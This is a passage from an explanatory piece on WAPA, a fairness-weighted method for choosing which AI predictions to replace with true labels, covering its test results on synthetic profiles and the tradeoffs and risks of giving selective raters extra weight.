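To choose the next question, WAPA estimates how much error a real answer would remove, then multiplies this by the person's weight and by (U + ε)^(ρ − 1), where U is the person's utility. Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and, in one version, ρ to −5. With these values, removing the same amount of error counts about twice as much for someone with a utility of 0.75 as for someone with 0.90.

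The main tests used synthetic people with written profiles. They measured the average gap between models trained entirely on the AI system's predictions and models trained entirely on the dataset's true labels. Using true labels for only 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of that gap, while the best rival method closed 50–59%. The version tested also gave double weight to a designated tenth of people.

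Most of the benefit seems to come from finding wrong predictions, not from favouring particular people. On two datasets, changing the fairness settings altered each measure of the final model by at most 0.13 percentage points. WAPA outperformed choosing questions at random by at least 0.37 points.

WAPA calculates utility separately for each person, so someone outside every group can benefit. But its measure of utility may not reflect how well a system serves selective people. As with average accuracy, a system could misjudge every comparison that includes an answer Ana loves, and her utility would still be about 0.98, so she would count as well served. Giving more weight to comparisons that might include a loved answer would help.

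### The case against extra weight

One objection to giving selective people extra weight is that it is elitist, because it treats them as better judges. The evidence that they judge better is weak, since the spread of their ratings can explain the restaurant results of Stoikov and colleagues. Giving everyone equal say avoids the objection because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It would also give the same protection to someone who loves nearly everything and strongly dislikes a few things.

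Extremists are harder to deal with. Giving each person's ratings equal variance limits their total influence but lets them concentrate it on a few answers. Someone who approves one answer in a million would have 500 times as much influence on that answer as someone who approves half of them. An organised group could exploit this by approving only answers that support its cause. A cap on the weight of any one approval would limit the damage, but it would also limit the influence of sincere people.

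Giving selective people extra weight also leaves the majority worse off. In Ana's example, choosing R over P takes one point from each of nine people to give her three. With one person like Ana among 1,000, the same choice would take 999 points from the others to give her three, and R would still win under the worst-off rule. A floor of 3 would take a third of a point from each of the others on average, which is less but still far more in total than Ana gains. Someone who accepts that loss must believe that helping the worst-off person matters more than the total.

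The choice between Q and R is much easier. The nine generous raters like both equally, so giving Ana's preference any weight is enough to choose R, and the others are no worse off.
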